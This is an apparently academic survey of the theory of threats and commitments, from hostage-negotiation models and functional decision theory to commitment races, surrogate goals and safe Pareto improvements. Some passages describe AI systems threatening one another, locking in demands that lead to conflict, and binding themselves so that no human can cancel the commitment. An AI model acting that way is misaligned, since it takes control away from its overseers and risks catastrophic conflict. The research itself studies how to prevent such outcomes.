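Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself never to negotiate with terrorists over hostages. In Sandler and Arce's description of the model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages fails. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. There are four possible outcomes: they don't attack, the attack fails, they take hostages and get what they want, or they take hostages and the government refuses.

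Let f be the chance that the attempt fails and p the chance that the government gives in once they have hostages. If the terrorists value a concession at x, a refusal at y and a failed attempt at z, they attack when

(1 − f)[px + (1 − p)y] + fz > 0.

A vow never to negotiate is meant to reduce p to zero. If y and z are both negative, a p of zero is enough to prevent every attack. If the terrorists gain from a refusal, so that y is positive, the government must also spend on making failure likely enough to outweigh that gain. If they gain from failure too, so that z is also positive, neither the vow nor the spending can stop them.

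Sandler and Arce list four conditions that the policy depends on, and they consider each doubtful in practice. The terrorists must believe the vow, both sides must have all the relevant information, the terrorists must gain nothing except through concessions, and the government must spend enough on protection to make the terrorists' attempts fail.

The condition about information explains how even a sincere vow can break. When the government vows to refuse, it doesn't know whom the terrorists will capture. It may be right to expect that, for most hostages, conceding would be worse for it than refusing. But if the terrorists capture someone important enough, refusing will be worse, and the government will regret its vow. Terrorists choose whom to capture, so such hostages may not be rare among those taken even if they are rare in the population. A threatener who can create victims at will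 has an even easier task, because it can keep increasing the harm until the target gives in.

Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments with firm policies. During the Irangate affair of 1985–86, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists captured at Maalot in May 1974. To prevent such reversals, they argue, a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment for breaking its word. (Whether no-concession policies have reduced kidnapping in practice is a separate question, which depends on the historical record.)

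A later model by Lapan and Sandler, which Sandler and Arce also summarise, casts doubt on whether a government should aim for total refusal. In the model, the government doesn't know how strong a terrorist group is and can only judge from the scale of the group's first attacks. It does better to surrender when those attacks exceed a certain threshold than never to surrender. It sometimes regrets surrendering, because a weak group can use up its resources on one large attack. But against a group strong enough to win eventually, holding out only adds to the damage.

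### Binding oneself to let others suffer

Bob risks only his own savings, but a target that refuses a threat of suffering puts others at risk, usually without their agreement. Others also bear part of D, because whatever the target hands over could have helped someone. If the demanded resources would have spared a thousand animals from suffering, and handing them over would have stopped the threatener from tormenting a million, then refusing leads to the suffering of a thousand times as many animals as it spares.

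The best argument for refusing despite this is that the potential victims might choose that policy themselves. In an invented example, an employer has a thousand aid workers. If it pays ransoms, kidnappers take twenty workers a year, two of whom die in captivity. If it never pays, kidnappers take one worker a year and kill him. Before anyone is kidnapped, every worker has reason to prefer that the employer never pay, because this halves the risk of death. A worker who is later captured will want his employer to pay, but he has less of a complaint if he accepted the policy when he stood to benefit from it.

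Victims whom a threatener creates for the sake of a threat can't agree in advance to a policy of refusal. The argument for refusing has to be that most of them will never exist if threateners expect a refusal. That may be a very good argument to someone who wants less suffering, but it offers nothing to the victims who are created because the policy failed.

Moral theories disagree about how much it matters that the threatener, rather than the target, causes the suffering. If only outcomes count, it makes no difference. On other theories, the threatener bears most of the responsibility, so the target may refuse even when the odds somewhat favour conceding. Conceding can also be wrong in itself, for instance if the threatener demands help in harming somebody else. A target that is unsure which theory is right might weigh each by how likely it seems. But if the target also weighs them by how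 much is at stake under each, a theory that counts every victim equally will tend to dominate when there are millions of victims, even if the target thinks that theory is probably false.

Uncertainty about the odds is a bigger problem. Suppose the target is 90 percent confident in an argument that nobody will threaten a committed refuser, and thinks that if the argument is wrong, the chance of an executed threat is one half. Then r is 5 percent. That is low enough for Bob, but 50,000 times too high for a target facing a single threat whose harm is a million times the demand. Such a target would need more confidence than any argument about how strangers will behave deserves. The risks of complying could still justify refusing, since a target known to comply may attract many threats and complying sometimes fails to prevent the harm. For threats of astronomical suffering, nobody has a good estimate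 of the risk of refusing or the risk of complying.

Risk aversion usually favours paying, because a payer accepts a small certain loss to avoid a large uncertain one. If Bob values money by its square root, a standard way to model someone who minds large losses more than proportionally, the highest risk he'll accept falls from 10 percent to about 5. The same attitude in Alice barely protects him, because she risks only $500 and the chance of payment she needs rises only from 33 percent to about 34. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that ensuring future agents are vulnerable or risk-averse enough to fear making threats might help, but this does little unless they also have a lot to lose. If paying also carries a serious risk of executed threats, a risk-averse target has no general reason to prefer it.

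Very small probabilities cause problems whether the target ignores them or counts them. A target might decide to ignore any risk below, say, one in a million, and refuse. But a million independent risks of that size add up to a 63 percent chance that at least one comes true, so whether the rule justifies refusing depends on whether the target considers its refusals singly or together. If the target instead multiplies every harm by its probability, however small, it becomes vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. The stranger can always describe a larger harm, and others can copy him. Threats would then multiply until the target had nothing left to pay with.

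A target could compromise by refusing all threats except those of catastrophic harm. It would then not have to stand by during a catastrophe, but threateners would learn how much harm to threaten. The target could keep the exception secret, but a threatener who knows how much the target cares about suffering is likely to guess it.

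## Refusing by one's decision theory, and the race to commit first

So far Bob has needed something to hold him to his refusal, such as a contract, a delegate or a reputation. Some decision theorists think he could do without these. On their view, if the threatener can predict Bob well enough, it is rational for Bob to refuse even after the threat has arrived, when paying would save him money.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

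In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly, and runs the program only if she predicts that he will pay. He learns by letter that the program is running.

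Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories of rational choice, an agent picks the act with the best effects. The victim cannot change a prediction the blackmailer has already made, so he can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, and he pays. Under the other standard theory, evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had done, and here he pays for much the same reason. The blackmailer can foresee this, which is why she ran the program. Both kinds of victim would gladly have bound themselves to refuse beforehand, given the chance.

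Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory. A functional agent treats its decision as the answer that a fixed procedure gives to a problem, and asks which answer would turn out best, given that others may be working out the same answer. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a blackmailer who predicts her victim perfectly must have worked out what he will conclude. He therefore compares a world in which she foresaw that he would pay, and he loses $1,000, with one in which she foresaw that he would refuse, and never ran the program. He prefers the second, so he refuses, and because she predicted this, the letter never comes.

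Real predictors make mistakes. Suppose there is a chance e that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses e × $1,000,000 on average, while someone who pays loses $1,000, so refusing is better when e is below 0.1 percent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09 percent, so a refuser loses $900 on average. The functional agent would pay if e were 0.11 percent, but at 0.09 percent he refuses, even when he is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost him $1,000,000.

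This is the earlier condition r < nD/H for a single threat, so functional decision theory does not change the odds. It only replaces the contract or delegate that keeps the agent to its policy.

Its defenders argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. You then don't have to foresee the threat or pay for a device to bind yourself. They add that most people accept this reasoning elsewhere. In a well-known puzzle, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city if you promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. A causal or evidential agent would see no reason to pay once in the city. The driver can tell, so she leaves such agents to die, but she rescues functional agents because they will pay.

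Defenders of causal decision theory usually reply that these puzzles reward irrationality. They say it may be worth becoming a person who refuses blackmail, just as it may be worth taking a pill that makes you reckless, but that doesn't make the refusal itself rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the blackmailer responds only to what her victims do, whatever their reasons, so anyone can get the better treatment by predictably refusing.

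Proponents of functional decision theory admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about a fixed procedure giving a different answer, which is like asking what would follow if a sum came out differently. This matters because the agent has to judge how closely a threatener's prediction follows its own reasoning. A kidnapper who has read that a government usually pays ransoms, for example, hasn't reproduced the reasoning of the official who answers the telephone. If the kidnapper would have acted the same way whatever the official was going to conclude, an official who follows functional decision theory has no more reason to refuse than one who follows causal decision theory. The argument for refusing is therefore strongest when the threatener can inspect the target closely, for instance by reading an AI system's code, and weak for most threats between people.

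### Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Once Bob has refused, Alice has the same problem he had, since pressing the button now can only cost her money. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it was rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out. He gave up much of that view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994).

Gauthier begins with assurances. Suppose my crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and each of us does better if we harvest together. You'll help me only if you expect me to help you in return, but I'm about to sell my farm and move to Florida, so once you've helped me I have nothing to gain by helping you. If I always do whatever is best for me from that moment on, I can't sincerely assure you that I'll return the favour, and I harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that a rational person keeps an assurance if keeping it leaves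 her better off than if she had never given it. I should therefore return your help, because I'm still better off than if I had harvested alone.

Threats normally fail this test. Suppose we share the upkeep of a lane, and you plan to stop contributing because I would have to maintain my part anyway. I threaten to let the lane fall apart if you stop. If you stop regardless, carrying out my threat leaves me with a ruined lane, which is worse than maintaining it alone, as I would have done if I had never threatened you. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and if I know that I'm rational, I can't sincerely make it. By the same test, Alice shouldn't press her button, because pressing it leaves her with $9,500 and she would have $10,000 if she had never threatened Bob.

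Gauthier then makes an exception for policies. A firm might punish every competitor that cuts prices. One act of punishment may cost more than it recovers, but it is still rational if the policy as a whole has left the firm better off than having no policy. A rational agent can't sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would harm her more if it failed than the whole policy could ever benefit her, even if failure seems very unlikely when she makes it.

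This exception offers a target little reassurance, because "apocalyptic" here refers to the threatener's own losses. If Alice threatens many people, she benefits from her policy as long as more than a third of them give in. Carrying out a threat to torture millions of simulated beings would be catastrophic for them and for anyone who cared about them, but the threatener might lose only some electricity.

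Targets have more trouble passing Gauthier's test than threateners do. A vow to refuse is built like a threat, since it does its maker no harm if it deters and a great deal if it doesn't. If Alice's timer is already running, Bob ends up with nothing by keeping his vow, whereas without the vow he would have paid and kept $9,000, so a single vow fails the test. A policy of refusing passes only if it also keeps away at least nine other threats. If the harm is a million times the demand, one failure outweighs the savings from hundreds of thousands of successes, and refusing comes close to being apocalyptic for the target. Gauthier doesn't apply the test in this way. He suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting would-be threateners, and that threats might never make sense in a world of fully rational people.

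A functional agent would reject the test, because the test takes into account that the threat has arrived. Gauthier considered the alternative, close to his own earlier view, that an agent should stick to whatever plan looked best at the start. He objected that a threatener whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake, and that if she carries it out anyway, she knowingly continues on a course that is making her life worse.

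Agents who do stick to such plans are "updateless". They choose the policy that looked best before they learned their present situation and keep to it afterwards. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000 if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on heads. It lands heads, and he asks for the $100. Paying gets you nothing now, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. It refuses blackmail because a policy of refusing also looked best beforehand.

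### Threats without messages

If prediction can replace a binding device, it might also replace communicating the threat. Some philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether agents that never exchange signals could still threaten each other by reasoning about each other. In such an acausal threat, the threatener would adopt a policy of causing harm unless some distant target acted as it wished, expecting that the target could work this out and give in.

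Reading about such scenarios has distressed some people, especially versions in which a future AI system threatens those who imagine it. There are good reasons to ignore these scenarios.

One requirement is that the target model the threatener in enough detail to learn what it demands and that it would follow through. No human can do this. Someone who pictures a powerful being making demands has made up both the being and the demands, and learns nothing about the policy of any real agent. A real agent would know this, and so would see nothing to gain by threatening that person. An agent that could model a threatener accurately can also decline to do so.

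Acausal threats would also be expensive. The threatener must pick out a target and predict it accurately, and pays for this whether or not the target gives in. If predicting costs k, the earlier condition for a profitable threat becomes

pG > (1 − p)c + k.

If k is greater than the gain G, the threat isn't worth making even against someone certain to concede. The threatener also has little reason to carry out the harm, because the target will never see whether it did. The best outcome for the threatener is to be believed and then do nothing, so the target has no reason to believe the threat unless it can check how the threatener would behave.

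Finally, for any threatener we can imagine, we can imagine another that demands the opposite. Someone with no evidence about which of them exist has no more reason to obey one than the other, and obeying either would mean defying the other.

These reasons are weaker for very capable agents than for people. A civilisation that wanted to trade acausally would have to model distant strangers, and might come across threats in doing so. Prediction may become cheap for anyone with enough computing power. And opposite demands cancel out exactly only if they are equally likely, whereas evolution or the way civilisations build AI could make some goals more common than others. (Whether distant civilisations would develop norms against such threats is a separate question.)

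An online essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that an artificial superintelligence could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw and withdrawing the claim that resistance was easy. The author still defended a narrower claim, that the method could stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. An agent that commits before simulating the other side may well find that the other side has done the same.

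### The threatener's version of the argument

Threateners can use updateless reasoning too. Suppose Alice and Bob can predict each other. Alice could threaten only people she expects to give in, or she could threaten everyone and always carry out the threat when they refuse. Bob could refuse everyone, or he could give in only to threateners who would have gone ahead even if they expected him to refuse.

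| | Bob refuses everyone | Bob gives in to threateners who would go ahead regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only those she expects to pay | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 |
| Alice threatens regardless | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |

Alice does best to leave Bob alone if he is going to refuse everyone, and Bob does best to give in if Alice is going to threaten him regardless. Both outcomes are equilibria. Refusing is justified on the assumption that Alice's policy depends on Bob's, but threatening regardless is equally justified on the assumption that Bob's policy depends on Alice's. If Alice threatens and Bob refuses on these grounds, Alice loses $500 and Bob loses everything.

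The stakes make this gamble easier for Alice than for Bob. She gains by threatening regardless if she thinks Bob has a better than one-in-three chance of giving in to stubborn threateners. Bob's two policies differ only when Alice is stubborn, and then refusing costs him $10,000 instead of $1,000. Refusing everyone therefore leaves him better off only if it deters more than nine in ten of the threateners who would otherwise be stubborn. Targets can help one another, though, and threateners have less reason to, since a threatener gains nothing when someone else's threat succeeds.

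Bob might also ask why Alice is stubborn. If she made herself stubborn because she expected people to give in, a known policy of refusing could have changed her mind, so an updateless Bob refuses. If she is stubborn because of her upbringing (or, for an AI system, its training), his policy had no influence on her, and he does better to give in. However, this gives a threatener who chose to be stubborn an incentive to pretend that she was made that way.

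### Racing to commit

If the outcome depends on which side adapts its policy to the other's, each side wants to settle its own policy before learning about the other's. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this could lead powerful AI systems into disaster. The argument concerns consequentialists, meaning agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created their present options. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

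The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Which agent counts as committing "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it commits and has little to do with clock time, so two agents could race even if they lived in different centuries.

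Two agents can end up in conflict even if both want to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to resist and severely punish bullying, but define it slightly differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than a side would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of energy, and one can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the one that could use everything and 33 to the other. If each system holds to the definition that favours it, their demands add up to about 117 units, each considers the other a bully, and they go to war.

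Committing to refuse threats is safer in one respect than committing to a demand, because everyone can refuse threats without conflict if nobody makes any. Two parties who each demand most of the same resource can't both get it. Refusal has this advantage only as long as the parties agree about what a threat is.

Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents might make such a foolish commitment, because they would be less wise when they committed than they later became. They would be better off as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but this may not hold for AI systems. An AI system might bind itself just by altering its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races were a big problem, but thought the stakes high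 enough to justify far more work on them.

Human oversight might slow such a race, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can cancel it. This gives people who want to bargain hard a reason to hand over control to the agent, including control they would need if the commitment turned out to be a mistake.

### Two demands for 60 percent

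The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simple example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Each can check what the other has done, but only after a delay, so both may lock in their demands before either sees that the other has done the same. Their demands would then add up to 120 percent of the resource.

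To see when this is tempting, suppose that a clash leaves both with nothing, that they split the resource equally if neither has locked in a demand, and that an AI system with no locked demand gives way to one that has. Let p be the chance that the other has locked in its demand. Locking in yields 60 percent if the other hasn't, and nothing if it has. Waiting yields 50 percent if the other hasn't, and 40 percent if it has. Locking in is better on average if

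60(1 − p) > 50(1 − p) + 40p, which is the same as p < 0.2.

If each side thinks the other is less than 20 percent likely to have locked in its demand, both will lock in and both will lose everything. If they judge each other correctly, then in one equilibrium each locks in 20 percent of the time and they clash 4 percent of the time.

Greedier demands are more tempting here. If each AI system can demand x percent, locking in is better when p < (x − 50)/50. For a demand of 90 percent, the threshold rises to 80 percent, because a system that waits and then gives way gets only 10 percent, so it has little to lose by fighting. In the corresponding equilibrium, the two systems clash 64 percent of the time.

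Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled two bargainers who simultaneously choose whether to commit to a demand, and only afterwards learn how much they would lose by backing down. If both find that they would lose too much, they reach no agreement, even though both have behaved rationally.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen extended this work in 2008 with a model in which commitments are easy to attempt but sometimes fail. Suppose two people are bargaining over $10,000, and each can try to commit to demanding almost all of it. Each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time. Someone whose attempt fails is free to settle, and if both are free to settle, they split the money.

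| | The other person makes no attempt | The other person attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| You make no attempt | $5,000 on average | $500 on average |
| You attempt to commit | $9,500 on average | $950 on average |

If an attempt to commit costs less than $450, you are better off trying, whatever the other person does. The same is true for them, so you both try. Both commitments stick 81 percent of the time, leaving you both with nothing, and you each get $950 on average instead of $5,000. In general, Ellingsen and Miettinen found that if attempts stick with probability q, rational bargainers clash with probability q². If commitments never fail, one side can also end up taking everything, because it is pointless to pay for a commitment against someone who is certain to hold firm.

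These models leave out much that holds real bargainers back, such as reputation and the chance to talk first, but they do show that a clash requires neither stupidity nor malice. They also suggest that more reliable commitments can lead to worse outcomes, since raising q from 50 to 90 percent raises the chance of a clash from 25 to 81 percent.

### Learning more or committing sooner

An agent in a commitment race wants to know more before it commits, but learning more can weaken its position. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no decision theory removes this trade-off.

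In Chicken, a cautious driver could watch the other driver and hold her course only if he swerves. This guarantees that they won't crash, but if he learns of her strategy, he will drive straight at her, knowing she'll give way. By making her action depend on his, she lets him control it. If she had committed to hold her course whatever he did, he might have swerved.

This can happen even if she doesn't watch him, because thinking about what he is likely to do amounts to a rough simulation of him and might convince her that he won't swerve. She may therefore decide to stop thinking and commit at once, based on whatever vague opinions she has. If he reasons the same way, both commit and they crash.

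Updateless agents can fall into this trap because they follow the policy that looks best given their initial beliefs, which may be wrong. If an agent initially thinks that most others will give way, it will commit to being aggressive. A functional agent is no safer, since it also needs initial beliefs about how its own reasoning affects what others do. Soto argues that an agent can't solve this by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because if that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit it as before, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't using the information.

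In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such agents can learn, but answered that the earlier self still has to decide which facts the later one may act on. No rule settles this for every set of beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

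Another commenter suggested a compromise in which agents would always act on what they worked out by reasoning and be updateless only about what they observed, so that nobody would have a motive to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that everyone would accept this, because some agents might hope to exploit those who did.

Superintelligent agents might not find a way to avoid commitment races, because, as Soto points out, some tasks don't get easier as all agents become more intelligent. A better Go player can beat a human more easily, but finds it just as hard to beat a copy of itself. More intelligent agents would find better ways to cooperate, but also to take advantage of each other. Soto thought it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences would converge on one form of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races, though he allowed that in practice most thinking about other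 agents may be safe.

It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Agents that commit early bet everything on one guess, and many of them may ruin themselves. Agents that always adapt avoid ruin, but may lose most of what they have to those that commit early.

To commit early, Bob must vow to refuse before he knows who will threaten him, how stubborn they will be or how much harm they can do. If he waits to find out, Alice may set her timer before he commits.

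Bob could give in sometimes, but just rarely enough that threatening him isn't worthwhile. At his stakes, giving in slightly less than a third of the time would be rare enough. He would then lose less to threateners who can't be deterred than if he always refused. A commenter on Soto's essay made a similar proposal, that a driver facing someone committed to going straight should also go straight, with a high enough probability to make the other regret the commitment. But such a policy is also a commitment to risk disaster. Soto asked why it should persuade the other side to cooperate instead of adopting a still more aggressive policy, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

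### Commitments with conditions

An agent might avoid the dilemma by making its commitment depend on the other agent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they can read each other's commitments, each can commit to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment. Neither then gains by backing out. Kalai and colleagues developed this idea in 2010. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that this approach requires agents to reveal their commitments or even their source code, which may be impractical.

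Conditions work well there because both players prefer mutual cooperation to what they would otherwise get. Two agents that could threaten each other might similarly agree to make no threats. But a threatener with nothing to fear from its target gains nothing from such an agreement. Agents dividing a resource may both want to avoid a fight but still disagree about who should get the larger share.

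The two AI systems in the 60 percent example could each add an escape clause to drop their demand if they find that the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that they might not, because each may reason that the other would exploit the clause if it saw it, by demanding more, and that an unconditional commitment is therefore better.

| | B can drop its demand | B's demand is final |
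|---|---|---|
| A can drop its demand | A 50%, B 50% | A 40%, B 60% |
| A's demand is final | A 60%, B 40% | Both get nothing |

These are the same payoffs as in the original choice between waiting and locking in a demand. The AI systems now race to be the first to give up the escape clause, instead of racing to lock in a demand. A rule that no commitment becomes binding until both sides have seen it would prevent this, but only if neither could secretly commit before the rule took effect.

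An escape clause would be safer if it gave the other side no reason to demand more. This is part of the appeal of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how the parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. These changes aim to make a clash less destructive without requiring either side to lower its demand.

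## Redirecting threats to harmless targets

A refusal policy helps only by preventing threats. If Alice sets her timer anyway and Bob refuses as promised, he loses everything. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that is harmless to lose, meant to limit the damage in such cases by attracting the threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

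In Baumann's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent that fears death gives itself a second strong aversion, to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make a sphere instead, and the agent will take this just as seriously. If the threatener follows through, they make a platinum sphere and nobody dies.

Suppose Bob comes to hate such a sphere as much as losing $10,000, and making one costs Alice $499, a dollar less than pressing her button.

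| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with, judged by his original goals |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays, whichever threat Alice makes | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice makes the sphere | $9,501 | $10,000 |

Bob is equally likely to pay in response to either threat, so Alice does slightly better by threatening the sphere. Redirecting the threat doesn't deter her, since threatening Bob is as profitable as before. Bob benefits only in that an executed threat no longer ruins him. He still loses $1,000 whenever he pays, and the money may help Alice threaten someone else.

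Bob can combine a surrogate goal with a refusal policy. If 80 percent of executed threats hit the surrogate, his average loss per executed threat falls from $10,000 to $2,000. By the earlier break-even formula, refusing is then better than paying as long as the chance that the threat is executed is below 50 percent, up from 10 percent. But if the threatened harm is a million times worse than the demand, deflecting 80 percent of executed threats raises the break-even chance only from one in a million to one in 200,000. To raise it to 10 percent, someone facing such a threat would have to deflect all but one in 100,000 executed threats.

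That would be hard, partly because the threats that occur despite a refusal policy aren't typical. A threatener who never heard that Bob refuses to pay probably hasn't heard about the sphere either, and one who wants to see Bob suffer won't make a sphere instead.

### Choosing a surrogate

Above all, threatening the surrogate must be at least as good for the threatener as threatening the real goal. If the sphere costs Alice more than $500, she will keep threatening Bob's money. If it costs her much less, she will make more threats, because each will be worthwhile even with a smaller chance of success. Baumann therefore wants surrogates to be "threatener-neutral", leaving threats exactly as attractive as they were. This is difficult because costs differ between threateners and change over time. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, for example. Baumann suggests an agent might need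 a rule for picking a different surrogate in each situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the real goal.

The surrogate also shouldn't distract the agent from its other goals, which is why Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs. Another option is a dormant goal, which makes the agent averse to spheres only when somebody creates them to carry out a threat. But then the agent has to recognise threats, which is as hard here as under a refusal policy.

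The two goals must also be separate. If the surrogate goal is to prevent murders, a threat to kill the agent targets both goals at once. Even if they are separate, Alice might threaten both to put more pressure on Bob. It may help if his aversion grows with the size of the sphere, so that she can increase the pressure by threatening a bigger one instead.

Alice must also believe that Bob has the goal. If she thinks he is pretending, she'll threaten his money, which leaves him no worse off than before. Once he really hates spheres, he has a reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that people usually judge what others value by what they spend effort on, but an agent spends almost no effort on a good surrogate. Bob could waste some money on guarding against spheres to prove that he hates them. Developers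 of an AI system might avoid this waste by giving it a surrogate goal from the start and letting others inspect its goals.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it, because once it truly hated the surrogate outcome, it would have reason to remove that aversion or to protect itself with yet another surrogate. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though it isn't clear how to build this in without blocking useful changes. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. It would take threats against the surrogate seriously because that was the best policy from the start. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise notes in its 2026 research agenda that the target doesn't have to hate the surrogate outcome, as long as it concedes to surrogate threats as often as it would to equally credible threats against its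 real goal.

Surrogates are harder to arrange when many agents care about the same thing. Suppose Bob's relatives all want him to live, but each has a different surrogate. A threat to kill Bob puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere affects only the relative whose surrogate it is, so a threatener may prefer the threat to kill. The same problem arises with suffering, because a threat to cause it affects everyone who cares about the victims. They would need to coordinate on a surrogate, yet each might prefer an unusual one that attracts fewer threats.

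### When the threatener's costs are private

If Bob knew exactly what each threat would cost Alice to carry out, he could make the surrogate a dollar cheaper to harm and deflect every threat. But she may know things he doesn't, such as how her associates would react. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who knows both costs and threatens whichever goal is cheaper to harm. The target can deflect more threats by making the surrogate cheaper, but this weakens its bargaining position. If the two sides bargain according to the Nash solution, and the target is certain the threat is real, the threatener can demand an extra 50 cents for every dollar the surrogate saves her.

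The table applies the model to Alice, assuming that her two costs vary independently on a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100.

| How much cheaper the surrogate is on average | Threats deflected | Average increase in what Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $28 |
| $119 | 80% | $67 |
| $200 | 92% | $103 |
| $300 | 98% | $150 |

If Alice carries out one threat in ten, deflecting 80 percent of threats saves Bob an average of $800 per threat and costs him only $67. But deflecting all but one in 100,000 would require a surrogate that costs Alice about $600 less than pressing the button. Pressing the button costs her only $500, so she would usually profit from making the sphere and would make it even if Bob paid.

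Baumann concludes that no surrogate can deflect most threats while keeping the target's loss of bargaining power arbitrarily small. Some targets may have no surrogate worth adopting, though one could still be worthwhile if the threatened harm is very large.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised the idea. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. To tell whether an agreement is a Pareto improvement, the parties normally need to know what would have happened without it. Two drivers in a game of Chicken might both gain by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will agree if each expects the other to swerve anyway. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem because it leaves nobody worse off however they would have played the original game.

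In Oesterheld and Conitzer's set-up, players leave their decisions to representatives, such as lawyers or AI systems. Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives would reach in the original game G, which the players can't predict. An altered game G′ is an SPI on G if, for every player i,

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty,

where uᵢ is the value that player i originally placed on each outcome.

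The main example is the Demand Game, in which two countries want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Demand, with army | Refrain, with army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, with army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
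| Refrain, with army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each get −3.

The two parliaments can prevent this without deciding who should get the desert. They forbid their commissions to raise armies, and tell them to treat two unarmed demands as if that outcome were worth −3 to each country. The commissions then face a choice with the same numbers as before. If they would have gone to war, both countries instead send their leaders to claim the desert, and each gets 1. The payoffs of every other result are unchanged. Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because an unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5.

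The argument relies on two assumptions. The commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. (In the original game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they fight about 6 percent of the time. The change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.)

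An SPI only has to benefit the players themselves. Two companies could use one to avoid a price war, for example, and their customers would pay more.

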